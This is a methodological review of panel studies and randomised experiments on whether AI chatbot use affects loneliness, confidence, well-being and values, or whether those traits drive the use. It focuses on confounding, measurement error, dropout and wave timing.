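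Each model has to assume something that the data can't confirm. If a model allows same-wave effects in only one direction, the researcher has to choose that direction in advance. Muthén and Asparouhov simulated data in which the only same-wave effect was that of self-esteem on depression, with a true value of −0.43. A model that allowed only the reverse effect fitted the data exactly as well as the correct model and gave significant effects at every wave. Three of the four false effects were larger than the corresponding estimates of the real one.

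Their main alternative model estimates same-wave effects in both directions as well as lagged ones, and it recovered the correct direction in this simulation. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both variables within a wave. A new job that raises both AI use and ambition would violate this assumption. The same-wave effects also have to stay constant over at least some waves, while other parts of the process, such as carry-over, have to change enough for the model to separate the two directions. In simulations with 500 people and five waves, the model detected the effect of −0.43 between 56% and 79% of the time, depending on how they calculated the margin of error.

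They also reanalysed five real datasets, with two months to two years between waves. In one, a standard random-intercept model suggested that French pupils' grades affected their academic confidence a term later, while the model with both kinds of effect suggested an effect in the same term. Across the five datasets, the direction of an effect was often easier to support than its timing.

### A Finnish study of problematic internet use

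Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, give a real example of effects that appear only within waves. They surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times, every six months from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. Their 14-item scale measured poorly controlled internet use, including how often people thought about the internet when offline. The study did not measure values or AI use.

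In the paper's ML-SEM analysis, a person whose problematic use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.138 standard deviations higher on loneliness in the same wave. The effect of loneliness on problematic use was 0.118. The paper calls these effects strong, which is fair by the standards of such models. Neither variable had a detectable effect on the other 6 or 12 months later, and adjusting for stress and general mental health changed the same-wave results only slightly.

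The two same-wave effects are weaker evidence of mutual influence than they seem, because Marttila and colleagues estimated them in separate models. The model for loneliness assumes that loneliness doesn't affect problematic use within a wave, but they found such an effect in the other model. Both effects could reflect the same association, which could have come from influence in either direction or from an unmeasured event such as a divorce.

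The absence of later effects is also only weak evidence that there was no influence over time. About 5% of an unusual rise in loneliness, and 8% of an unusual rise in problematic use, remained at the next wave six months later. If the rises faded at a steady rate, about 60% to 66% remained from one month to the next, not far from the half in the monthly example. An effect that worked within weeks would therefore have almost disappeared by the next wave.

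Marttila and colleagues make a similar point with an example from other researchers, in which an aspirin does nothing within minutes, works well after a few hours and has little effect the next day. They also imagine someone who starts using the internet heavily four months after the first survey and becomes lonelier a month later. Both scores are high by the second survey, so the two appear to be associated at the same time, even though the heavy use came first and caused the loneliness. They recommend shorter gaps between surveys in future studies.

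### How noisy measures of use favour reverse causation

Even perfectly timed survey waves can mislead if people report their AI use inaccurately. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research comparing people's reports of their media use with automatic records, including findings that Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated their number of visits, and that TikTok users tended to overestimate their time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired survey answers with an analysis of conversations because people's answers may reflect how they see themselves more than what they do.

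Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than noise. This example assumes a reliability of 0.6 for self-reported AI use because no published figure is available here. It also assumes that true use correlates 0.8 from one wave to the next and 0.4 with a value in the first wave. If the value is measured perfectly and has no effect on later use, its correlation with true use at the second wave is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

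Noise weakens every correlation that involves use. The two measures of use now correlate 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The value correlates 0.31 with measured use at the first wave and 0.25 at the second. The coefficient for values predicting later use is:

c₁ = (0.25 − 0.48 × 0.31) / (1 − 0.31²) = 0.11

The true coefficient is zero, but the estimate is not, because adjusting for a noisy report of past use removes only part of the influence of true past use, much as in the earlier example of lasting differences.

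Noise also hides effects in the other direction. The next table adds a true effect of use on later values of 0.10 and assumes a carry-over of 0.7 for the value.

| Reliability of measured use | Values predicting use (truth: 0) | Use predicting values (truth: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

If a survey measures AI use with a reliability of 0.6, a researcher would conclude that values affect use more than use affects values, when in fact only use affects values. Noise in the value scores biases the result in the opposite direction and can make use appear to change values, so the overall bias depends on whether the survey measures use or values less reliably.

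Random intercepts don't remove this problem, and they can make noise a larger share of the remaining variation. In the Finnish study, the loneliness scale had an internal consistency of about .85, which suggests that up to 15% of the variation in scores was noise. Lasting differences between people accounted for 76.5% of the variation, so noise could make up more than half of the remaining 23.5%. This may explain part of the low carry-over between waves.

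Usage records would help if they covered phones as well as computers. Researchers can also ask about use in several ways at each wave and estimate the noise from how well the answers agree. Neither approach fully corrects errors that depend on respondents' values. For example, people who value conformity may be more reluctant to admit using AI where others disapprove of it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a design that could detect such reluctance in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 504 people directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study on the survey platform Prolific, and gave another 1,996 a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them.

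### When the questions or the assistants change

Studies define heavy use differently. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked people whether they used chatbots for at least an hour a day on average. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) counted daily or weekly use as high-frequency, a category that included 63% of its students. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) asked people how many days they had used chatbots in the past 14. Someone who asks two quick questions every Monday would be a high-frequency user by the second measure, but not a heavy user by the first.

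A panel that asked about days of use in one wave and hours in the next could create a false effect of values on use. Suppose people who love novelty check an assistant briefly every day, while others use one for three long sessions a week. The novelty lovers will seem to go from heavy to light use, and the others from light to heavy. Valuing novelty will then "predict" a fall in AI use, although nobody's habits have changed. Subtracting the average for each wave won't fix this, because the new question affects the two groups differently.

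Questions about lifetime use are also a problem because an honest answer can change from no to yes but never back. Sehgal and colleagues, for example, asked about any past AI help with a study. A panel with only such questions couldn't show whether people's values change when they stop using AI.

Keeping the same wording is necessary but may not be enough, because people can come to understand a question differently. Marttila and colleagues checked statistically that their scales worked the same way in all six waves. Panels of AI users need the same check, especially for questions that use the word "AI". Some respondents may once have taken it to mean only chatbots and may now apply it to features built into search engines and office software. When researchers have to change a question, they can ask a random half of the panel the old version and the other half the new one to see how much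 of any shift in answers comes from the wording.

Assistants also change between waves. A message that once produced a paragraph may now start a long piece of work, so the same number of messages can mean much more reliance on AI. An update may also change the advice an assistant gives. If one version makes users value independence more (an effect of 0.2) and its replacement makes them value it less (−0.2), a model that assumes a constant effect could estimate roughly zero. Leszczensky and Wolbring held effects constant across waves in their ML-SEM models, and Muthén and Asparouhov's two-way model requires some constancy to work.

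New versions can also change who becomes a heavy user. An assistant that is good only at writing code will attract different people from one that is also enjoyable to talk to, so the influence of values on use may differ between 2024 and 2026. Researchers can let the coefficients vary from wave to wave, but this makes the estimates less precise. They should also record which assistant and version people use, because comparing people who received an update at different times could help separate its effect from other changes in the same period.

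## What panel studies of AI users have found about direction

Researchers who follow AI users over time have mostly measured loneliness, well-being, confidence or thinking skills, not values. They still have to work out which way causation runs, since lonely or unconfident people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonely or unconfident, or both. When judging such a panel, it helps to ask whether the researchers surveyed people before they began using AI, whether the analysis removed lasting differences between people, whether there was a good reason for the gap between waves, and whether the researchers logged AI use or relied on people's memories.

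### Loneliness and social chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four countries for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, given four months apart. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Only 979 answered all four surveys, and another 466 answered three.

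Each survey covered the previous four months. Participants reported their social chatbot use, meaning how often they had turned to a chatbot for company, conversation or help with a personal decision. Between 26% and 30% had done so at least once. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over that period and completed a broader measure of social connection.

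In Folk and Dunn's panel study, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people who increased their chatbot use tended to report more isolation four months later. When the analysis used social connection instead of isolation, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call this initial evidence and urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

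The two-way result for isolation is weaker evidence of causation if the analysis didn't separate each person's lasting levels of isolation and chatbot use from temporary changes in them. In that case, a stable tendency for lonely people to use chatbots more could produce a positive coefficient in both directions.

The four-month lag is also inexact, because each survey asked about the whole period since the last one. Someone who felt isolated in late April and turned to a chatbot in early May could report the two in separate surveys, although they happened days apart. If both had happened in March, they would have appeared in the same survey, and the lagged coefficients would not have reflected the connection.

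Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving, breaking up and becoming a parent, but these did not predict a later rise in social chatbot use. This is only weak evidence against the idea that upheaval leads people to use chatbots more, since few people separate or move house in any four months. Breakups did tend to precede lower social connection, which in turn predicted more chatbot use, but the resulting increase could easily be too small to detect in a panel of this size. If a breakup lowered connection by 0.3 standard deviations, and a drop of a full standard deviation raised chatbot use by 0.1, the breakup would raise use by only 0.03.

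### Why two measures of loneliness gave different answers

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. She would expect chatbots to subtly change how isolated people feel, but not to reshape their sense of social connection, which she describes as part of how people see themselves in general. If she is right, an effect on values could be even harder to find, because values are also fairly stable.

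Measurement error could also explain why chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Suppose that loneliness and chatbot use correlate at 0.3 because lonely people use chatbots more, that true loneliness correlates at 0.8 from one wave to the next, and that chatbot use has no effect on it. If a single question measures loneliness with a reliability of 0.6, a cross-lagged model gives a false coefficient of 0.08 for chatbot use predicting later loneliness. With a longer scale and a reliability of 0.9, the false coefficient is 0.02. In a panel of 1,500 people, the false coefficient would usually be statistically significant with the single question but usually not with the longer scale.

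The reliabilities in this example are invented, but single questions tend to be noisier than scales. The example assumes that chatbots have no effect, yet it reproduces the pattern that Folk and Dunn found for chatbot use and later loneliness.

A significant result for only one of the two measures also doesn't show that the effects differ. Coefficients of 0.08 and 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.03, fall on either side of the usual significance threshold, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

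The path from loneliness to later chatbot use is better supported because it appeared with both measures. Noise in a loneliness measure would only weaken this path, but noise in people's reports of chatbot use could create it, and both analyses relied on those reports.

### Low confidence and reliance on AI

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, used a random-intercept model, which separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person over time. They analysed answers from 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities in eastern China. The students answered surveys in February, April, September and November 2025, with gaps of about 9, 21 and 9 weeks.

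Six questions measured students' reliance on AI for literary writing, such as whether they relied on it to generate ideas. Another seven measured their confidence in writing poetry, prose and short fiction themselves. The outcome is therefore confidence in one skill, and reliance means handing creative work to AI, not using it often or for long periods.

When students were less confident than usual, they tended to rely on AI more than usual at the next wave (standardised coefficient −0.28). The coefficient for reliance predicting later confidence was −0.09, just short of significance (p = 0.07). This is the best evidence among these panels that a supposed outcome of AI use can drive that use.

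The margin of error around the smaller coefficient runs from about −0.18 to +0.01, so the true effect of relying on AI on confidence could be zero or well over half the size of the effect in the other direction. The result therefore isn't evidence that relying on AI leaves confidence intact. Du and Yu make the same point with simulations. If the true effect were the size they estimated, a study like theirs would detect it only 53% of the time, and would need about 700 students to detect it 80% of the time.

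In a direct test, the coefficient for the path from confidence to reliance differed from the one for the path from reliance to confidence (p = 0.003). Du and Yu play this down because they had ample power to detect the first path but not the second. That seems too cautious, since the two standard errors are almost the same (0.050 and 0.048) and the study had less power for the second path mainly because its estimated effect was smaller. Their stronger reservation is that one discouraging episode could lead a student to use AI within weeks, while confidence might erode only after years of handing work to it.

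The summer gap is harder to explain. If the effects had carried over steadily from week to week, the coefficient for confidence predicting reliance should have been noticeably weaker after 21 weeks than after 9. On the scale Du and Yu used for this comparison, it was −0.23 across the two shorter gaps and −0.25 across the summer. Steady fading would have made the summer figure roughly −0.15. The scores were also no less stable over the summer. Reliance correlated .59 between April and September and .60 between September and November.

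Perhaps only time spent in term matters, because little changes while students are away from their courses. The summer estimate is also too imprecise to rule out some fading. Either way, the study can't show how many weeks pass before a loss of confidence leads to more reliance.

In Du and Yu's study, lasting differences between students made up only about 30% of the variation in reliance and a quarter of the variation in confidence. Lasting differences between people accounted for far more of the variation in loneliness in the Finnish study of problematic internet use. Du and Yu therefore had plenty of change within individual students to analyse, and researchers studying values will probably have less.

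Students reported both measures themselves, which could inflate the main result. A student who has lost confidence may start to describe the same use of AI as "relying" on it. Records of what students asked AI to write would help rule this out.

### Gradients that did not predict later change

Some panels have found that heavier users are lonelier or less happy at the time of a given survey, but did not find that earlier use predicts a later decline. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. They measured use with the intensity scale from their earlier survey, which combines time spent and emotional attachment. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions, including ones on life satisfaction and loneliness.

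Zhang and colleagues found no detectable direct association between how intensively people used chatbots in the first survey and their well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and later intensity (−0.03, p = 0.51). They nevertheless conclude that sustained engagement with AI companions predicts lower well-being. The significant association was between intensity and well-being within the follow-up survey (−0.08). Because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (0.42), Zhang and colleagues multiplied 0.42 by −0.08 to get an indirect association of −0.03.

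This calculation assumes that intensity affects well-being within the follow-up survey. The same −0.08 could appear if unhappy people turn to chatbots more, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether earlier well-being predicts later use. They attribute the association to chatbots displacing time with other people, but they measured in-person time only in the follow-up survey, so users may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company.

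Zhang and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that the intensity that mattered lay somewhere between the two surveys, by replacing follow-up intensity with mixtures of the two measurements. The association with well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. Either a fast-acting effect of chatbots on well-being or an effect of unhappiness on chatbot use would produce this pattern.

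The Japanese study *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) found a similar contrast in a larger sample of 3,533 adults followed for six months. It distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, including conversation, seeking advice, programming and translation. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier, and loneliness was in turn associated with lower well-being. This indirect association between use and well-being did not appear over time.

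The paper suggests the effects may be short-term. Stable selection would explain the contrast equally well, since people who are consistently lonelier than others may also consistently ask ChatGPT for more advice. The survey could also have missed a real effect because the effect was too small or the survey was badly timed to detect it.

Programming was the exception. It was linked to declining well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the link. When seven uses are tested, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck, assuming the tests are independent. The result is worth checking in another sample, perhaps one that also records deadlines and workload.

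### How dropout and quitting can distort a gradient

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample between surveys. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. Most of the people lost had stopped using Prolific, the platform where the researchers recruited them.

This kind of dropout can create a false trend. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the original 1,182 people and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. At least part of that apparent fall could have come from happier people being less likely to return.

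Dropout can also create a usage gradient where there was none. In the next example, half of the heavy users and half of the light users care strongly about independence, and nobody's values change. Heavy users are less likely to return, and so are people who care strongly about independence.

| | First survey | Share who return | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users, independence matters a lot | 250 | 40% | 100 |
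| Light users, independence matters less | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Heavy users, independence matters a lot | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Heavy users, independence matters less | 250 | 40% | 100 |

In the second survey, independence matters a lot to 40% of light users and 33% of heavy users. A researcher who compared the two surveys could conclude that heavy use had made people care less about independence. Checking the same people's earlier answers would reveal the error, because the heavy users who took both surveys answered the same way the first time.

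That check fails if people drop out because their values have changed. Suppose heavy use lowers the importance people place on tradition by 10 points for 20 of every 100 users and has no effect on the other 80, so the average effect is 2 points. If three quarters of the changed users and a quarter of the others drop out, 5 changed and 60 unchanged users remain. The average effect among them is about 0.8 points, less than half the effect in the full group.

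Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a method for samples in which some people are more likely than others to be observed. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from baseline answers and from how many tasks the person had completed successfully on Prolific. They then added a correction term to the equations for well-being:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the estimated probability that the person returns, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. λ is about 0.2 for somebody with a 90% chance of returning and 1.8 for somebody with a 10% chance. If people who returned despite a low estimated probability have unusually low well-being for reasons the survey didn't measure, the coefficient on λ should reflect this.

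For this to work well, something has to affect whether people return without otherwise affecting their well-being. Experience on Prolific seems to have been meant to do this, and it strongly predicted returning. But people who take many paid online surveys may differ in other ways, such as being short of money or having more time alone.

The Heckman correction accounts only for who returned to the survey, not for who quit using chatbots. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 had quit. Zhang and colleagues counted these people's current use as zero, then repeated the analysis with only the 331 who had continued. The main conclusion held in both analyses, but the association between current intensity of use and well-being was −0.08 with the quitters and −0.12 without them.

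Quitting could matter more for values. Suppose 100 people use an assistant daily, and 50 of them care strongly about tradition. The assistant's advice annoys many of these 50, and 25 of them quit, compared with 5 of the others. The share of daily users who care strongly about tradition falls from 50% to 36%, although nobody's values have changed. A survey of current users only would find the 36% and have no record of the people who quit.

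Self-selection can also conceal an effect. If an assistant led some people to value independence more, and they then stopped asking it for advice, the change would show up among former users. Researchers therefore need to keep surveying people after they quit and record when and why they quit.

Du and Yu's checks on dropout are a good model for other panels. They kept 77% of their students to the end. Those who left had started with almost the same reliance and confidence as those who stayed, and changes between the first two waves did not predict who left later. Their main analysis also used every available answer, including those from students who missed later surveys. But no such check can detect a change that happened after a student's last survey and caused them to leave.

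### A result from a model without random intercepts

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about AI using a standard cross-lagged model. They surveyed 372 medical students at the start of a year of supervised hospital rotations, after six months and after twelve. Students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis scored higher on critical thinking six months later, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.22. The coefficients from critical thinking to later participation were 0.09 and 0.08, and only the 0.09 was significant.

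Because the model had no random intercepts, able or curious students who were always high on both measures could have produced some of these effects. The correlations suggest lasting differences between students. Critical thinking correlated .68 between the first two surveys and .74 between the last two. If scores carried over only from one survey to the next, the correlation between the first and last surveys would be about .50 (.68 × .74), but it was .61.

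The published correlations also raise doubts about which direction is stronger. Applying the two-variable cross-lagged formula to them gives:

| | Start to six months | Six to twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| AI participation predicting critical thinking | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Critical thinking predicting AI participation | 0.13 | 0.15 |

On these figures, critical thinking predicts AI participation slightly better than AI participation predicts critical thinking. The published model also includes students' understanding of AI, age, gender and grades, and it may adjust for measurement error, so the two sets of coefficients need not match. But the claim that AI participation comes first depends heavily on those modeling choices.

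Yang and colleagues also fitted a model with the causal order reversed, and it matched the data less well. They report a significance test for the difference, but the usual test does not apply because the two models have the same number of degrees of freedom. Even a better fit would not establish the direction, and they acknowledge that unmeasured causes could explain the pattern. Another reason not to generalise is that senior doctors supervised these students closely and helped them to question what the AI told them.

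### How the panels compare

| Study | Outcome | Surveyed before AI use began? | Lasting differences removed? | Gap between waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Emotional isolation, social connection | Only for people who took up social use during the study | Unclear | 4 months |
| Du and Yu | Confidence in creative writing | No | Yes | 9, 21 and 9 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Well-being | No | No | About 12 months |
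| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | Well-being, loneliness | Unclear | Partly, by modelling change | 6 months in total |
| Yang and colleagues | Critical thinking | Unclear | No | 6 months |

None of the five panel studies appears to have logged AI use. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked people to estimate their daily time on Character.AI over the past week.

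The lack of a baseline is most serious in the Character.AI study. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month to join, and half had used it for over a year, so any change during their first months had already happened. Folk and Dunn had a better baseline because about 70% of their participants reported no social chatbot use at any given wave. Those who later started using social chatbots had therefore answered at least one survey beforehand, although some may already have used chatbots for other things.

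Du and Yu said they spaced their surveys to reach students at comparable points in each semester. That makes the surveys easier to compare, but it doesn't show that confidence takes nine weeks to affect reliance. Zhang and colleagues' gaps averaged about a year but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 88 days, so their estimates mix shorter and longer lags.

### The missing panel on values

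No published panel study seems to have tracked people's everyday AI use alongside their values, moral views or political attitudes and tested for effects in both directions. Searches may have missed one, particularly if it is recent or part of a large household survey.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised language models, has the most relevant measures. Its questionnaires cover political views and moral foundations, and include a short version of Schwartz's value survey, in which people rate each value from 0 to 8 as a guiding principle in life. However, it studies the effect of personalising a model, not whether people's values lead them to use AI more.

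*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* includes a three-wave study of 124 people. They first judged moral dilemmas alone. A week later, those assigned a chatbot discussed the dilemmas with it, and two weeks after that, participants judged them alone again. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots, the study can't show who would have chosen to use one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* recorded how many times a week participants already used AI and for how many months they had used it. Those answers could show whether frequent users held different moral views at the start of the study, but not whether the views or the use came first.

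The findings on loneliness and confidence are a poor substitute for evidence about values. People who are lonely or stuck on a blank page have an immediate reason to open a chatbot, whereas caring about tradition probably influences AI use more slowly, through a person's choice of work, friends and advisers. Effects on values may also be small. Du and Yu's simulations suggest that about 700 people are needed to detect a coefficient of 0.085 reliably over four waves. An effect half that size would require roughly 2,800. If only 46% answered every survey, as in Folk and Dunn's panel, researchers would have to recruit about 6,100 people to get that many complete sets of answers.

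## Experiments that change people's AI use

Panel studies observe the AI use people choose themselves. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign who uses an assistant, or how they use it, and then compare the groups. Most experiments on AI users have measured loneliness or reactions to the AI itself. A few have measured moral judgements or political leanings, which are closer to values.

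### Why random assignment breaks the path from values to use

If half of 1,000 people prize independence, and 70% of that half choose to use AI heavily compared with 30% of the rest, there will be 500 heavy users, of whom 350 (70%) prize independence. Among the 500 light users, only 150 (30%) do. This 40-point gap exists before AI has influenced anybody. If a researcher instead assigns each person to heavy or light use by tossing a coin, about half of each group will prize independence, because a person's values can't affect the toss. Chance will usually leave a gap of 2 or 3 points, and less in a larger study.

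Random assignment also balances the groups on traits that nobody measured and on changes that were already under way, such as a slow loss of interest in tradition. But because AI use is assigned, the experiment can't show whether people's traits affect their AI use in everyday life. Even if a trial finds that AI makes people value independence more, people who already value independence may also be more likely to take up AI outside the trial.

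Random assignment protects against self-selection only if researchers compare participants by their assigned groups. If some participants promise to avoid AI for a month but use it anyway, they probably like or need it more than most people do, so dropping them from the analysis would reintroduce self-selection.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from any device. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The 14-day group also reported seeing people in person more often, but there was no clear effect on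 mood or general well-being. The study did not measure values.

Participants had to live in the United States, rely mainly on ChatGPT, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have done so for at least a month and browse mostly with Chrome. They also had to accept $40 a week to stay off AI. People whose jobs depend on an assistant would probably have refused, so the result may not hold for the most dependent users. It also doesn't show what happens when a non-user starts using AI.

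People can still leave a study after being randomly assigned. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus was $80 for the longer abstention and $5.71 for the shorter one. If the one-day group had stayed at the higher rate, about 37 more of its members would have answered. By a rough calculation, they would have cancelled the effect only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the rest of their group. That seems unlikely, and an analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave produced similar estimates.

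The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. Long use may gradually displace other people's company, which would explain the result for account age, but the study did not assign account age at random. People who signed up early may differ in age, work or taste for novelty, and giving up AI may affect them more for reasons unrelated to their years of use. The lack of a link with daily time is also weak evidence that the amount of use doesn't matter, because people estimated their own time and the study excluded anyone who used AI for less than 15 minutes a day.

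Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. ChatGPT records, which 326 people shared, showed no significant difference. Either people who had earned money by abstaining overstated how much they had changed, or the records missed a real drop. The estimates from the records are too imprecise to distinguish a large drop from none. This makes it unclear whether the difference in loneliness that remained at that point (0.16 standard deviations) was a lasting effect of the break or a sign that the break had not fully ended.

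### Choosing a partner, then getting one at random

In everyday life, people who want to use AI usually do, which makes it hard to separate the effect of using it from the effect of wanting to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a partner, told them which kind it was, and let the pair exchange text messages for five minutes. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. The combined analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, about two thirds of whom had chosen the AI.

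The design produces four groups. The next table shows each group's satisfaction with the conversation relative to that of people who chose a human and got one. The figures come from the differences Shi and colleagues report between pairs of groups.

| | Talked to a human | Talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a human | 0 | +0.52 |
| Chose an AI | +0.08 | +1.30 |

If everyone had received their choice, a researcher would have seen only the top-left and bottom-right groups, whose satisfaction differed by 1.30 points. Among people who talked to a human, those who had wanted an AI were only 0.08 points more satisfied, which is the part of the gap due to selection. The remaining 1.22 points are how much getting an AI instead of a human raised satisfaction among people who had wanted an AI.

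The effect was much smaller among people who had wanted a human, at 0.52. The average effect across everyone in the two experiments was about 0.98, so the gap of 1.30 would overstate it by a third. Most of that excess arises because the people who chose AI benefited more from it, not because they would have been more satisfied anyway. An effect measured among willing AI users may therefore overstate the effect in the general population.

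Shi and colleagues conclude that people rate AI support above human support only if they chose it. The results for empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue fit this claim. The results for satisfaction fit it less well, since the 0.52 is itself statistically significant in the combined data. The AI's messages to both kinds of people were equally empathetic when rated by computer, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

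After the conversation, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one for a future emotional experience, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared regardless of what people had chosen at first. Shi and colleagues describe this as AI making people more willing to use it again, but the group sizes suggest another explanation. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI. The AI group's share rose by about 2 points, while the human group's fell by about 17. The second question asked about a future experience, so the shares before and after aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference may be due more to an awkward five minutes with a stranger putting people off strangers than to the AI conversation drawing people to AI. A third group that talked to nobody would help distinguish these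 explanations.

The assignment was not perfectly random either. People waiting for a human partner were sent to the AI if nobody was free within three minutes, and a technical error sent an entire batch of 50 people to the AI. The researchers corrected the error by discarding some of that batch and recruiting more people to the human group. These lapses depended more on timing than on people's preferences, so they probably did little to bias the results.

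A study of values could use the same design. Researchers would ask people how much they want to use AI, then randomly assign them to heavy or light use for several months. Within the light-use group, they could compare people who had wanted heavy use with those who hadn't, to see whether their values differ even without heavy use. Comparing heavy and light users among the people who had wanted heavy use would show how heavy use affects their values. Researchers would have to watch for disappointment, because people who wanted heavy use but were assigned light use may answer questions about independence or authority differently out of irritation.

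### The conditions people got and the amount they chose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and contact with other people. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

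The conditions changed the type of use and not the amount, so the randomised result doesn't show that the link with amount is due to selection. If every group averages ten minutes a day, comparing the groups can't show what an extra ten minutes would do. The link with amount is as ambiguous as a link in any survey, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer. Settling it would require randomly assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

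Shi and colleagues report a different outcome from the same 28-day trial of 981 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
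| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters seems to make people more willing to do so again. If they act on that willingness, a small early difference in who tries AI for personal advice could grow without any change in values. However, Shi and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to.

In the "before" column, the personal group was already 11 points ahead of the impersonal group, a larger gap than chance would normally produce between random groups of about 330 people. Only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis. People who disliked telling a chatbot their problems may have dropped out of the personal group, leaving it with more willing participants. The finding probably stands, because Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial answers and the gap more than doubled during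 the trial, but the groups no longer had the balance that random assignment gave them.

The researchers also found that people chose AI more often after the trial if it had validated their feelings more during it, but they did not randomise how often the AI gave validation. Someone who confides in a chatbot receives more validation and may already be fonder of chatbots.

### Experiments on moral judgements

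*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closer to testing effects on values. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight scenes on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to shift their judgement, arguing for leniency if their first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it made small talk on subjects such as cats and dogs.

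When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people analyzed rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after small talk. These changes are sizeable for a five-minute conversation, but they concern particular scenes, not people's lasting priorities. The chatbot had less consistent effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

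Because the first rating determined the direction of the argument, some of the change could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose nobody is persuaded, the average rating is 6, and first and second ratings correlate at 0.6. People who start at 7.5 would then average 6.9 the second time, and people who start at 3.2 would average 4.3. These averages are close to the real results.

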